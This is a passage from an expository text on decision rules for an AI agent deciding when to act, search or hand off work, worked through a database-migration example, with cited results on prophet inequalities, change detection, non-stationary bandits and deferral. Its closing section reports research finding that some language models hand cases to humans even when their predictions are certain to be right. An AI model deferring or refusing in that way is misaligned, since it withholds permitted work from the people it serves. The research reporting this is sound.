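Now suppose cloud providers offer the company money to move its database to them. One offer arrives each day and expires that night. The agent sees the amounts and wants the highest expected payoff. The usual benchmark is a prophet, an observer who sees all the offers in advance and takes the highest. A rule has a guarantee of 0.5, for example, if its expected payoff is at least half of the prophet's for every distribution of offers.

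If an agent knows that each of two successive offers is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100, it should accept a first offer above 50, the average of the second. Its expected payoff is 62.5, which is 94% of the 66.7 expected by a prophet who sees both offers before choosing.

With other distributions, the agent can do worse relative to the prophet. Suppose one provider offers 10 for certain, and the next offers 1,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. The agent expects 10 whichever it chooses, while the prophet expects 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 10 = 19.9. When offers come from different known distributions, as here, the agent can guarantee at most 1/2 of the prophet's expected value, compared with about 0.745 when they are independent draws from one known distribution.

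Correa, Dütting and colleagues (2018), in *Prophet Inequalities for Independent Random Variables from an Unknown Distribution*, asked how far the 0.745 guarantee falls if the agent doesn't know the distribution. The agent can always use the secretary rule. Independent draws from one distribution are in random order, so the agent accepts the highest offer with probability at least 1/e and gets at least 1/e, or about 0.37, of the prophet's payoff. Correa and colleagues proved that no rule has a better guarantee for long sequences, even though this calculation counts nothing for the times when the agent accepts the second-highest offer and leaves out what the agent could learn from the amounts.

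### Why the offers teach too little

The proof shows that for any rule, there are distributions in which the amounts don't help. With two offers, a rule is a probability p(x) of accepting a first offer of x. Consider p(x) for every positive whole number x. These infinitely many probabilities all lie between 0 and 1, so infinitely many of them must be nearly equal, for example close to 0.4. If every offer is one of the corresponding amounts, the agent accepts the first offer about 40% of the time, regardless of its size. For longer sequences, Correa and colleagues use Ramsey's theorem, a result about patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. It yields a set of amounts for which the agent's response to a new highest offer depends only on how many offers came before.

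From such a set they build a distribution with a rare jackpot. With ten offers, each one is the jackpot with probability 0.01 and otherwise one of 1,000 ordinary amounts. The jackpot is at least 1,000 times as large as any ordinary amount. It appears in about 10% of sequences but accounts for about 99% of the prophet's expected payoff. The agent's payoff therefore depends almost entirely on whether it accepts the highest offer, and the amounts don't help it decide, so it again faces the secretary problem.

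A rule that accepts any offer 1,000 times larger than all earlier ones might let the agent recognise the jackpot, but it fails on another distribution in which the ordinary offers are just as far apart.

This limit applies to the worst distribution for each rule, which may be very different from the offers a real agent receives. In the example with two offers between 0 and 100, an agent that accepts one blindly gets 75% of the prophet's payoff. The limit means an agent can't be sure of getting more than 1/e of the prophet's payoff unless it knows something about its offers before they start.

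### How much past data the agent needs

The agent can get that knowledge from records of earlier offers from the same distribution. Suppose it has nine past offers and expects ten new ones. Under Correa and colleagues' rule, the agent accepts the first new offer if it is higher than all nine. Otherwise, it adds that offer to the nine, removes one of the resulting ten at random and uses the highest of the remaining nine as the threshold for the next offer.

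The nine amounts provably behave like nine fresh draws at every step. Each new offer the agent reaches therefore has a 1/10 chance of being the highest of ten draws. An accepted offer has the same expected value as the prophet's payoff, so the agent's expected share of that payoff equals its chance of accepting any offer, 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65. As the sequence gets longer, this share falls toward 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632.

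A number of past offers that grows more slowly than the number of new ones doesn't improve on 1/e at all. At the other extreme, Correa and colleagues came as close as they liked to 0.745 with a number of past offers proportional to the square of the number of new ones. For a hundred new offers, that means some multiple of 10,000 past ones. Correa, Dütting and colleagues (2020), in *Unknown I.I.D. Prophets*, credit Rubinstein and colleagues with reducing this in 2020 to a multiple of the number of new offers itself, where the multiple depends on how close to 0.745 the agent has to come. They also improved the guarantees for smaller records:

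| Past offers available | Guarantee proved by 2020 | Upper limit for any rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Half as many as new offers | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| As many as new offers | 0.649 | 0.693 |
| A large multiple of the new offers | Close to 0.745 | 0.745 |

For offers from different distributions, one past offer from each is enough to match the guarantee of 1/2 for known distributions.

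An agent may have a list of scenarios instead of past data. For instance, it may know how likely providers are to be competing hard, and exactly how offers are distributed when they are and when they aren't, but not which situation it is in. The 2020 paper proves that 1/e can still be the limit for such an agent if the list is long enough. It leaves open whether a short list allows a better guarantee.

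### When a better offer is a reason to keep looking

An agent with a list of scenarios can still calculate its best policy, but the policy may be counterintuitive. *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown* (Rothschild, 1974) studies a buyer who pays for each price quote. If the buyer knows the distribution of prices, his best policy is to accept any price below a fixed reservation price. If he doesn't, he learns about it from each quote, and his best policy may be to refuse a low price even though he would have accepted a higher one.

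Suppose the agent asks consultants for quotes on the migration, and each request costs 2. In the busy season every consultant charges 50. In the quiet season each one charges 40 or 10 with equal probability. The agent doesn't know which season it is.

If the first quote is 50, it is the busy season and every other quote would also be 50, so the agent should accept. If the first quote is 40, it is the quiet season. The agent can expect to find a price of 10 after two more requests on average, for a total of 14, so it should refuse. It accepts the higher quote and refuses the lower one because much lower prices are available only in the quiet season.

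The evidence doesn't have to be conclusive. Gershkov and Moldovanu (2011), in *Optimal Search, Learning and Implementation*, give an example with two offers between 0 and 1, where higher is better and the agent has to decide on the first before it sees the second. With probability 0.2 the market is ordinary and offers are spread evenly, with an average of 0.5. With probability 0.8 the market is generous and most offers are close to 1, with an average of 0.92. The agent should accept the first offer if it is higher than the expected second one:

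| First offer | Belief that the market is generous | Expected second offer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.2% | 0.50 | Refuse |
| 0.60 | 15% | 0.56 | Accept |
| 0.80 | 80% | 0.84 | Refuse |
| 0.95 | 96% | 0.91 | Accept |

An offer of 0.6 would be very unusual in a generous market, so the agent concludes that the market is probably ordinary and accepts the offer as a good one. After an offer of 0.8, the market still looks generous, so the agent waits for a better offer. It accepts offers between 0.513 and 0.691, refuses those between 0.691 and 0.895, and accepts anything higher.

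Such a rule gives the people making the offers a reason to lie if they know about it. In Gershkov and Moldovanu's setting, people report how much they value an item, and someone who values it at 0.8 would do better to claim 0.6. To keep reports honest, the agent has to use a single cutoff. The best cutoff in this example is 0.895, but with it the agent refuses some offers it would be better off accepting.

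McMillan and Rothschild (1994), in *Search*, explain why a fixed reservation price works when the distribution is known. After refusing an offer, the searcher is in the same position as before, so it should judge the next offer by the same standard. Learning about the distribution changes the searcher's position. The right to go back to earlier offers, which has no value under a fixed standard, can then become valuable because a searcher that has lowered its standard may want an offer it refused.

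Rothschild found that the set of acceptable prices usually grows during the search. A buyer who keeps seeing high prices becomes discouraged, and there is always some number of quotes after which he will accept anything. Rothschild also proved that the buyer again has a reservation price, though one that changes with each quote, if the buyer's prior belief is a Dirichlet distribution. Such a buyer acts as if he had already seen a certain number of quotes at each price, and he adds one to the count for each new quote. A quote of 40 then makes further quotes of 40 more likely and reduces the probability of every other price by the same proportion. It can't be evidence that prices of 10 are common, as it was in the example.

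An operator who sees an agent refuse 40 and later accept 50 therefore can't conclude that it is searching badly. De los Santos and colleagues found similarly puzzling behavior in 2012 among people buying books online, who often went back to an earlier shop without trying all the others and weren't more likely to stop searching after a low price. *Non-Reservation Price Equilibria and Consumer Search* (Janssen, Parakhonyak and Parakhonyak, 2014) shows that both patterns are consistent with sensible shoppers who look at one shop at a time and learn from each price. In its model, shoppers don't know the sellers' costs, so a high price may mean that every shop is expensive or that this one has a high markup. Large uncertainty about costs may even benefit shoppers, because they compare more prices and sellers have to compete harder.

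An agent that doesn't know the distribution can also hand off the search to someone who does. In *Delegated search with hidden information and no monetary transfers*, Bajoori and Wirtz (2022) consider a client who gives an expert a maximum price. If the expert fails to meet it, the client believes more strongly that prices are high and may raise the limit. An expert who wants an easier job could therefore report failure to get a higher limit.

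### Learning reservation values

An agent that searches the same sources many times can learn about them. Weitzman's rule helps because it uses only one number for each source, the reservation value. Atsidakou, Caramanis and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual Pandora's Box*, study an agent that faces a new search in every round, such as finding the cheapest supplier of a conversion tool for each of many database migrations. Before each search, the agent sees features of the task, such as the size of the database. Each supplier's price distribution can change arbitrarily between rounds, as long as the supplier's reservation value depends on the features in a fixed way that the agent can learn.

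Since a low price p is better here, the reservation value σ is the price at which E[max(σ − p, 0)] equals the inspection cost c. The agent doesn't have to estimate the distribution to find it. It can choose σ to minimise the average of

½ × max(σ − p, 0)² − c × (σ − p)

over the prices it observes. The slope of this expression is max(σ − p, 0) − c, which averages zero exactly at the reservation value.

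Suppose a supplier charges 20 or 60 with equal probability and an inspection costs 5. The reservation value is then 30, because 0.5 × (30 − 20) = 5. If the agent's current estimate is 40, a price of 20 gives a slope of 15 and a price of 60 gives a slope of −5. The average slope is 5, so the agent should lower its estimate. At 30, the two slopes are 5 and −5, so the estimate doesn't change on average.

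Atsidakou and colleagues compare the agent with one that knows all the reservation values from the start. They prove that its regret over T rounds with n sources is at most

2n × √(T × r(T)),

where r(T) is the regret of the method that estimates the reservation values. If r(T) were √T, an agent with two sources would lose at most 0.4 per round on average over 10,000 rounds and 0.13 over a million. Regret also grows more slowly than the number of rounds if the agent sees only the prices it has paid to inspect.

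Without the fixed link between features and reservation values, the problem becomes intractable. The guarantee also applies to long-run averages, so it is of little use to an agent that will migrate only a few databases.

### Guarding against the worst of several models

In some tasks the agent has neither past data nor probabilities for its scenarios. It may have forecasts from several experts but no way to tell which is right. A cautious agent can then calculate each plan's expected payoff under the forecast least favourable to that plan, and choose the plan with the highest result.

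*Timing decisions under model uncertainty* (Auster and Kellner, 2023) applies this criterion to an agent that gains by waiting but may run out of time. Suppose the migration is worth 40 now, 80 after one week and 100 after two, because the agent keeps improving its plan, but it is worth nothing if the old server fails first. The early-failure forecast gives a 40% chance that the server fails in the first week and no chance that it fails in the second. The late-failure forecast gives no chance of failure in the first week and a 40% chance in the second.

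| Plan | Early-failure forecast | Late-failure forecast | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrate now | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Migrate after one week | 48 | 80 | 48 |
| Migrate after two weeks | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The agent plans to wait two weeks. If the server survives the first week, migrating is then worth 80 under both forecasts, while waiting another week is worth 100 under the early-failure forecast and 60 under the late-failure forecast. The agent therefore migrates immediately, a week earlier than planned.

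The forecasts agree on the value of migrating immediately and differ only in the risk of waiting. A cautious agent always uses the forecast with the highest risk in the period just ahead. Auster and Kellner prove that it therefore acts as soon as acting is optimal under any one of the forecasts. This matches its original plan if the same forecast gives the highest risk throughout. If the highest-risk forecast changes over time, as it does here, the agent may act before the date it planned.

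An agent with a single set of probabilities doesn't have this problem. If it gives each forecast a probability of 0.5, it plans to migrate after one week, because the expected value is 64, compared with 60 for migrating after two. After a quiet week, migrating is worth 80 and waiting is worth 75, so it keeps to its plan.

Riedel, whose 2009 paper was among the first on stopping with several models, avoided such reversals by assuming rectangularity. This means that the set of models includes every combination of one model's probabilities for one period with another's for the next. Auster and Kellner note that the assumption prevents the worst case from changing over time. In the example, the agent would have to add a forecast with a 40% risk in both weeks. Waiting two weeks would then guarantee only 0.6 × 0.6 × 100 = 36, so the agent would plan from the start to migrate after one week. The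 plan would be consistent, but the agent would be guarding against a forecast that neither expert made.

### When doubt about payoffs prolongs the wait

The agent can make the opposite mistake if the forecasts also differ on the value of migrating. Suppose that in the safe forecast there is no risk of server failure, and migrating is worth 45 now, 50 after one week and 60 after two. In the risky forecast, the chance of failure is 50% each week, but the values are twice as high, at 90, 100 and 120.

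| Plan | Safe forecast | Risky forecast | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrate now | 45 | 90 | 45 |
| Migrate after one week | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Migrate after two weeks | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The agent plans to migrate after one week. At the end of the week, migrating guarantees 50, its value under the safe forecast. Waiting another week guarantees 60, since it is worth 60 under the safe forecast and 0.5 × 120 = 60 under the risky one. The agent therefore waits, and ends up following the plan that had the lowest guarantee at the start.

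The agent delays because it is pessimistic about the payoff. It judges migrating immediately by the forecast with the lowest value, and under that forecast waiting is safe. Auster and Kellner show that an agent that doesn't foresee its own changes of mind will keep waiting until the best date under the model with the lowest payoff, however small the disagreement about payoffs is. A tiny doubt can therefore move such an agent from the earliest date that any model recommends to the latest.

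An agent that foresees changes in its preferences can prevent the delay by acting before they happen. In the example, the agent knows that if it waits one week it will wait two, which guarantees only 30, so it migrates now for 45. It would prefer to migrate after one week if it could trust itself to. A designer could instead let the agent commit to that date, which would secure the guarantee of 50. For agents that plan ahead, small doubts about payoffs have only small effects, and as the doubts vanish, the date of action approaches the earliest date that is best under any model.

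Auster and Kellner also consider an agent that drops models as evidence against them accumulates. It keeps only the models under which the observations are at least some fraction as likely as they are under the best-fitting model. As time passes without a failure, evidence builds against the highest-risk models, so the agent becomes more willing to wait.

Suppose migrating is worth 80 after one week and 100 after two. One forecast puts the risk of failure at 50% each week, and another puts it at zero. After a week without failure, an agent that keeps both forecasts migrates, because waiting guarantees an expected payoff of only 50. An agent that keeps only forecasts at least 60% as likely as the best one drops the risky forecast and waits. But one week without failure is only two-to-one evidence against the risky forecast, and if that forecast is right, waiting reduces the expected payoff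 from 80 to 50.

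## Rules for environments that change

An agent that has learned the right probabilities can still make bad decisions if they later change. When the migration agent could run two tests, each 80% accurate, its best policy was to hand off after a failure, test again after a pass and migrate after two passes, for an expected loss of 15.24. Suppose a database software update then cuts the tests' accuracy to 60%, and the agent doesn't notice.

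Both tests now pass in 30% of cases (0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.16). After two passes the agent believes that its plan is right with probability 0.974, but the correct figure is 0.84. Its expected loss has three parts:

- tests, at 2 + 0.54 × 2 = 3.08,
- wrong migrations, at 0.048 × 100 = 4.8, and
- hand-offs, at 0.70 × 20 = 14.

The total expected loss is 21.88, so the agent would do better to hand off at once, with a loss of 20. The agent is right to migrate after two passes, because migrating then has a lower expected loss (16) than handing off. But this reduces the loss by only 4, and only in 30% of cases, which averages 1.2, while the tests add 3.08.

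### What can change

The fall in the tests' accuracy is a change in the agent's evidence. The task, the costs and the recipient can change too. The table shows one example of each for an agent that can run at most two tests.

| What changes | Example | Loss under the old rule | Best rule now | Its loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 15.24 | Old rule | 15.24 |
| Task | 50% of plans are right, down from 70% | 18.20 | Old rule | 18.20 |
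| Evidence | Tests are 60% accurate, down from 80% | 21.88 | Hand off at once | 20 |
| Costs | Handing off costs 5, down from 20 | 7.14 | Hand off at once | 5 |
| Recipient | The engineer is right 80% of the time, down from 100% | 26.04 | Migrate after one pass; retest after a failure | 22.36 |

The harder task raises the loss but doesn't change the best rule. The less reliable engineer reverses the rule, because handing off then has an expected loss of 40. The agent should therefore migrate after a single pass and use the second test only after a failure, to try to avoid a hand-off.

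An agent can read a new fee off a price list, but it has to infer the other three changes from outcomes. A rising average loss alone doesn't show which of them has happened.

### Detecting a change

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a rule for detecting a change at an unknown time, now known as CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". Suppose the agent later learns whether each test verdict was correct. For each outcome x, it adds

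log [ P(x after the change) ÷ P(x before the change) ]

to a running sum, as in Wald's test. A correct verdict adds log(0.6/0.8), or −0.29, and a wrong one adds log(0.4/0.2), or 0.69. If the sum falls below zero, the agent resets it to zero. It raises an alarm when the sum reaches a set level.

Without the reset, a long good record would delay detection of a change. After 1,000 outcomes at 80% accuracy, the sum would be about −92. If accuracy then fell to 60%, the sum would take about 870 more outcomes just to return to zero.

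With an alarm level of ln 1000, or about 6.9, false alarms are at least 1,000 outcomes apart on average. Ten wrong verdicts in a row are enough to trigger an alarm. After the fall to 60%, the sum rises on average by 0.6 × (−0.29) + 0.4 × 0.69 ≈ 0.105 per outcome, so the alarm comes after roughly 6.9 ÷ 0.105 ≈ 66 verified outcomes. This estimate ignores the resets and any overshoot of the alarm level.

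The average rise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much evidence one observation gives that the change has happened. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same formula to detecting when a language model starts to make things up. It estimates a divergence of about 3.5 per token from 33 signals, so each token gives over 30 times as much evidence as one verified migration test.

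A higher alarm level makes false alarms much rarer but slows detection by a much smaller factor. At ln 100, the agent detects the fall after about 44 outcomes, and false alarms are at least 100 outcomes apart on average. At ln 1,000,000, detection takes 132 outcomes, and false alarms are at least a million outcomes apart on average.

*Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains that no single rule with a given rate of false alarms minimises the delay in detecting a change for every possible time of change. In 1971 Gary Lorden therefore judged rules by their worst average delay over all times of change and all earlier observations. He proved that CUSUM is nearly optimal by this standard when false alarms are rare. George Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal, and *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) notes that this holds for every limit on false alarms.

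Small changes take much longer to detect. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75% takes about 940 outcomes, even with a CUSUM designed for it. In the migration this delay does no harm, because the old rule is still the best one at 75%. It beats handing off at once until accuracy falls below about 65%. The agent has to choose which accuracy to test for, and it makes sense to pick one at which it would act differently.

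### When nobody checks the outcome

Detection takes longer if the agent doesn't see every outcome. After the fall in accuracy, the agent runs an average of 1.54 tests per task, so it gets 66 verdicts from about 43 tasks. But it can verify all 66 only if the engineer reports whether the agent's plan was right for every task she takes over.

If she does the work without reporting back, the agent finds out whether a plan works only when it carries out the plan itself. The failure rate of these plans rises from 2.6% to 16%. A CUSUM on these failures, with the same alarm level, needs about 42 migrations to raise an alarm. The agent now migrates in only 30% of tasks, so this takes about 139 tasks instead of 43. The agent loses 1.88 more per task than it would by handing off immediately, so the missing reports raise the expected damage before the alarm from about 81 to 261.

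If an agent responds to the alarm by handing off every task, it stops running tests. It then won't find out if a later update makes the tests accurate again, and it will lose 4.76 per task after that update for as long as it keeps handing off.

### Forgetting old data

An agent can continually discard old observations instead of waiting for an alarm. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs drift, and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. The agent estimates each option's payoff from the last w rounds, called a sliding window, and adds a margin that is larger for options with little recent data. It then chooses the option with the highest total, so it sometimes returns to options it has neglected.

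In environments that change, the agent is judged by dynamic regret, its total shortfall against the best option in each round. Suppose one conversion tool succeeds in 90% of the first 500 migrations and 50% of the next 500, and a second tool does the reverse. Either tool alone averages 70%. An agent that always uses the first tool has no regret against the best fixed choice, but its dynamic regret is (0.9 − 0.5) × 500 = 200 successful migrations.

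The achievable regret depends on how much the payoffs change in total, which researchers call the variation budget, B. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of features that describe an option, Cheung and colleagues' bound on dynamic regret over T rounds is

w × B + T ÷ √w.

The first term comes from outdated observations and grows with the window. The second comes from chance variation and shrinks with it. For 8,000 rounds and a budget of 1:

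| Window | Outdated data | Chance variation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 800 | 900 |
| 400 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 200 | 1,800 |

A window of (T/B)^(2/3), here 400, makes the two terms equal and gives a regret of about B^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Up to constants and logarithms, no method can do better, because an opponent could force this regret by splitting the rounds into blocks of length H and shifting the payoffs by about 1/√H at the start of each. A block is too short for the agent to detect such a small difference reliably, so the agent loses about √H per block and T/√H in total. The shifts use up T/H^(3/2) of the budget, so the shortest blocks the budget allows have length (T/B)^(2/3), and the agent's total loss is again about B^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

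If the environment keeps changing at a steady rate, the average loss never approaches zero, unlike in a fixed environment. With a change of 0.001 per round, the average loss stays at about 0.1 per round however long the agent works.

### When the amount of change is unknown

The best window depends on B, which nobody knows in advance, so Cheung and colleagues let a second learning algorithm choose the window. At the start of each block of rounds, this algorithm picks a window length from a list and restarts the first algorithm with it. The total payoff in the block serves as feedback on that length. They call this method "bandit-over-bandit" because "bandit" is the standard name for a problem in which an agent sees only the payoff of its own choice.

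In Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu's longer paper, *Hedging the Drift* (2019), the bound for this method is B^(1/3) × T^(2/3) + T^(3/4), again ignoring constants and logarithms. The second term is the agent's added loss from not knowing B. It is the larger term only if B is below T^(1/4), or about 9 for 8,000 rounds, so not knowing B matters most in environments that barely change. According to the paper, Chen and colleagues (2019) removed this penalty for a fixed set of separate options.

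The variation budget also counts changes that don't affect which tool is best, such as all tools becoming slightly better or worse together from one migration to the next. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) counts only the number of times the best option changes, S. With K options, it proves a regret bound of about √(K × T × (S + 1)), even if the agent doesn't know S. Suppose two tools' success rates move up or down together by 0.01 at each of 8,000 migrations. The variation budget is 80, which gives a bound of about 1,700. The best tool never changes, so S is 0 and the new bound is about 130.

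Their algorithm keeps a list of options that could still be the best and removes one when the evidence rules it out. It also retests removed options at random. Detecting a difference of ε takes about 1/ε² trials, so the algorithm runs short retests fairly often to catch large improvements and long ones rarely to catch small ones. If it has removed every option, the best one must have changed, so it starts again with the full list.

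All these methods learn by trying options that may be bad. When the agent is working on a copy of the data, a failed conversion is an acceptable way to learn that a tool has deteriorated. If each trial could destroy customer records, the agent would need the guarantees against catastrophe discussed above, which don't rely on trial and error.

### Pausing updates

Lee, Jin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* that an agent in a changing environment should sometimes stop updating its policy, rather than update as often as it can. Their agent forecasts how valuable its actions will be at a future date and adjusts its policy towards that forecast. If it adjusts too early, its policy suits conditions that haven't arrived yet. A shop faces the same problem when it expects its customers' tastes to shift by the end of the month but doesn't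 know on which day.

Lee and colleagues split each period into a phase when the agent updates its policy and a pause when it keeps the policy fixed. In their upper bound on dynamic regret, the term for incomplete learning is smallest with no pause, while the term for changes in the environment is smallest with some pause. A third term, for forecasting errors, has a limit that doesn't depend on the split. In a stationary environment, incomplete learning is the only remaining consideration, so the bound is lowest if the agent never pauses.

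The result applies to the bound, and the actual regret may behave differently. Part of the improvement comes from how the bound measures change. For each step, it counts all the change since the current phase began, then adds these counts together. The count restarts from zero when the pause begins. If the environment changes by 1 at each of six steps, the total is 15 without a pause and 6 if a pause begins after three steps, even though the environment changes by the same amount in both cases.

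In small experiments on two simulated movement tasks with changing rewards, constant updating didn't always earn the most reward. This gives operators a reason to try different update schedules, but it doesn't establish that pausing updates usually helps.

### A recipient whose reliability changes

Learning to defer, in its basic form, treats the recipient's reliability as fixed. Mou and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Alshabibi and colleagues in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. If an engineer's accuracy fell similarly, from 83% to 72%, the agent's threshold for acting alone would fall from 0.63 to 0.52 at a cost ratio of 0.2.

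Under Mou and colleagues' rule, a case goes to the expert if the expert is currently at least as likely as the classifier to be right. They estimate the expert's chance of being right in two ways. One version learns a separate hand-off score for each position in a working session, such as the 30th image. The history-aware version uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one case to the next. Its inputs are the current case and whether the expert's last verified answer was correct. In use, it gets this feedback only for cases it has handed off, and otherwise keeps the last known result.

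They compared both with an ordinary rule that ignores time:

| Test | Ordinary rule | Score per position | History-aware rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, annotator 454 | 90.38% | 93.83% | 93.70% |
| CIFAR-10 images, annotator 1004 | 91.51% | 93.52% | 93.66% |
| CIFAR-10 images, annotator 54 | 93.93% | 94.86% | 94.84% |
| Hate speech, steady decline | 90.70% | 91.62% | 92.05% |
| Hate speech, warm-up then fatigue | 91.14% | 92.37% | 92.48% |
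| Hate speech, improvement with practice | 93.03% | 93.43% | 93.90% |
| Chest X-rays, general patients | 0.792 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| Chest X-rays, emergency patients | 0.774 | 0.807 | 0.806 |

The percentages are the accuracy of the classifier and expert together. The X-ray figures are the probability that a case with a given finding scores higher than a case without it.

Mou and colleagues simulated the experts in these tests. For the CIFAR-10 images, they used the accuracy curves of three real annotators. For the X-rays, they took the pattern from a study of radiologists' fatigue and amplified it to make the methods easier to tell apart. The gains on X-rays were therefore measured under a larger decline than the fatigue study found.

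In a replay of the three annotators' real answers to 200 images each, the history-aware rule beat the ordinary rule by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points. These gains are close to the simulated results, though the 0.8-point gain could be due to chance.

Most of the benefit came from knowing the time. Without feedback on the expert's answers, the history-aware rule lost at most 0.36 points on the images. Feedback helped more when the expert's accuracy temporarily fell in a way the training hadn't covered, but even then it added at most 0.58 points for annotator 454 when accuracy dropped by 15 points. An operator who knows that an engineer tires in the afternoon could therefore get much of the gain from a schedule. In these simulations, accuracy depended only on the time, so handing off fewer cases didn't reduce the expert's fatigue.

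A system that rarely hands off cases can't detect when the expert recovers, so Mou and colleagues suggest that it occasionally hand one off to check.

### Random requests for help

*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* uses random requests of this kind to limit an agent's mistakes without assuming fixed probabilities. The agent first drafts an answer alone and then decides whether to ask for support, which can be anything that could improve its output, including a person's advice, a database query or more information.

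The operator sets a limit on the missed-support error. Among cases where support would have materially improved the agent's answer, this error is the share in which the agent acts alone. The agent should ask for support as rarely as possible while staying within the limit. The value of support is the probability that it would help with a given case and draft. The paper proves that under the best policy, the agent asks whenever this value is above a threshold and chooses at random whether to ask when the value equals the threshold.

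Suppose an agent has 100 tasks. Support would help with probability 0.8 on each of 20 tasks, 0.3 on each of another 30 and 0.1 on each of the remaining 50, so it would help on 30 tasks on average. If the agent may miss 20% of these, it has to catch 24. Asking for support on the whole first group catches 16, and asking on 27 of the second group catches the other 8. The agent therefore asks for support on 47 tasks and works alone on the rest. As with other limits on error rates, the right threshold for asking depends on the mix of tasks, which may change.

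The online version therefore adjusts its threshold as it works. It gives each case a score that estimates the value of support, and the agent asks for support whenever the score reaches the threshold. The agent also asks with a small probability μ when the score is lower, because it can learn whether support would have helped only by getting it.

The threshold moves only after support has helped. If the agent asked because the score was high enough, the threshold rises slightly. If the agent asked only by chance, the threshold falls by much more, because the agent would usually miss such a case. With an error limit of 10%, μ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, the threshold rises by 0.001 in the first case and falls by 0.08 in the second. These movements balance when one in nine of the helpful cases scores below the threshold. The agent asks for support in a tenth of those cases by chance, so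 it misses 10% of all helpful cases.

The same feedback improves the score. This reduces unnecessary requests, but the error limit holds even if the score is poor.

### Results on four tasks

The paper tested the method on medical diagnosis, questions about data tables, household planning and hard maths problems, with Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini. Support consisted of further test results, database queries, details about the home and hints from a stronger model. For comparison, each model also decided for itself when to ask. The results for Gemini-2.5-Flash were:

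| Task | Support would help | Model asked | Helpful cases missed | Expected misses if it asked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 34.1% | 47.1% | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Data tables | 19.0% | 45.7% | 42.5% | 54.3% |
| Household planning | 51.4% | 63.2% | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Maths | 4.2% | 65.4% | 14.3% | 34.6% |

The last column is 100% minus the share of cases in which the model asked. In diagnosis, the model chose when to ask no better than a weighted coin toss would have. In maths it chose better, but it asked in about two-thirds of cases, although support would have helped in only one of 24.

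The researchers then set the error limit for each task and model to the error rate the model had reached by itself, and compared the number of requests under each method. A score learned from a numerical representation of the prompt led to fewer requests than the model had made alone in all 12 combinations of task and model. A score that applied learned corrections to the model's own confidence did so in 11. Uncorrected confidence was unreliable and sometimes led to more requests.

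The missed-support error doesn't count cases in which support does harm. When given further medical evidence, Qwen-2.5-7B corrected 10.6% of its diagnoses, yet its accuracy fell from 37.4% to 36.9%, so it must have changed about 11% from right to wrong. The method counts each of these as an unnecessary request, just like one that changed nothing. The tests also used fixed datasets, so they don't show how quickly the threshold recovers after a sudden change.

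### A guarantee over many rounds

The error limit holds for any sequence of cases, including one in which the task, the evidence and the recipient all change. But it holds only up to a margin that shrinks as the number of helpful cases N grows. With a confidence of 95%, μ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, the bound for a limit of 10% is:

| Helpful cases so far | Guaranteed limit on the share missed |
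|---|---|
| 1,000 | 79% |
| 100,000 | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 12% |

In the experiments, the error approached its target in all 12 combinations, so the bound is probably very conservative. Still, it gives almost no formal guarantee to a company that migrates a few hundred databases.

The guarantee covers only the average miss rate, even over a million cases. All the misses it permits could fall in the weeks after a change, when the old threshold is wrong, and a single one could destroy the customer records.

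## How language-model agents decide in tests and in use

Most language-model agents don't use any of the algorithms above. Whether they act, ask or hand off depends on their training and their prompt, so researchers have to infer their decision rules from their behaviour.

### The thresholds that models use

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred the decision rules of the eight models whose calibration they measured. The models predicted loan approvals, toxic comments, hotel cancellations and which of two films a viewer had rated higher.

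Each case took two turns of a conversation. In the first turn, the model read the case and a hint about how predictable such cases are, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then made its prediction. In the second turn, it chose whether to act on that prediction or hand the case off to a human.

Every model handed off less often as the stated accuracy rose, but at the same accuracy some handed off far more often than others. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's hand-off rates and defined the model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which the line crossed 50%. The last column of the table shows how many times worse than a hand-off an error would have to be for that threshold to be optimal.

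| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 hand-offs |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | None |

A threshold above 100% means the fitted line stays above a 50% hand-off rate even for predictions that are certain to be right. The line is a rough summary because several models' hand-off rates rose and fell irregularly.

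These prompts didn't say how bad an error or a hand-off would be, so none of the thresholds was wrong. Most of them would be wrong in the migration, where an error is five times as bad as a hand-off. An agent with GPT-5-mini's threshold would migrate at a belief of 0.7, for an expected loss of 30, when handing off would lose only 20. One with GPT-5-nano's threshold would hand off even after a passed test had raised its belief to 0.875, for a loss of 20, when migrating would have an expected loss of only 12.5.

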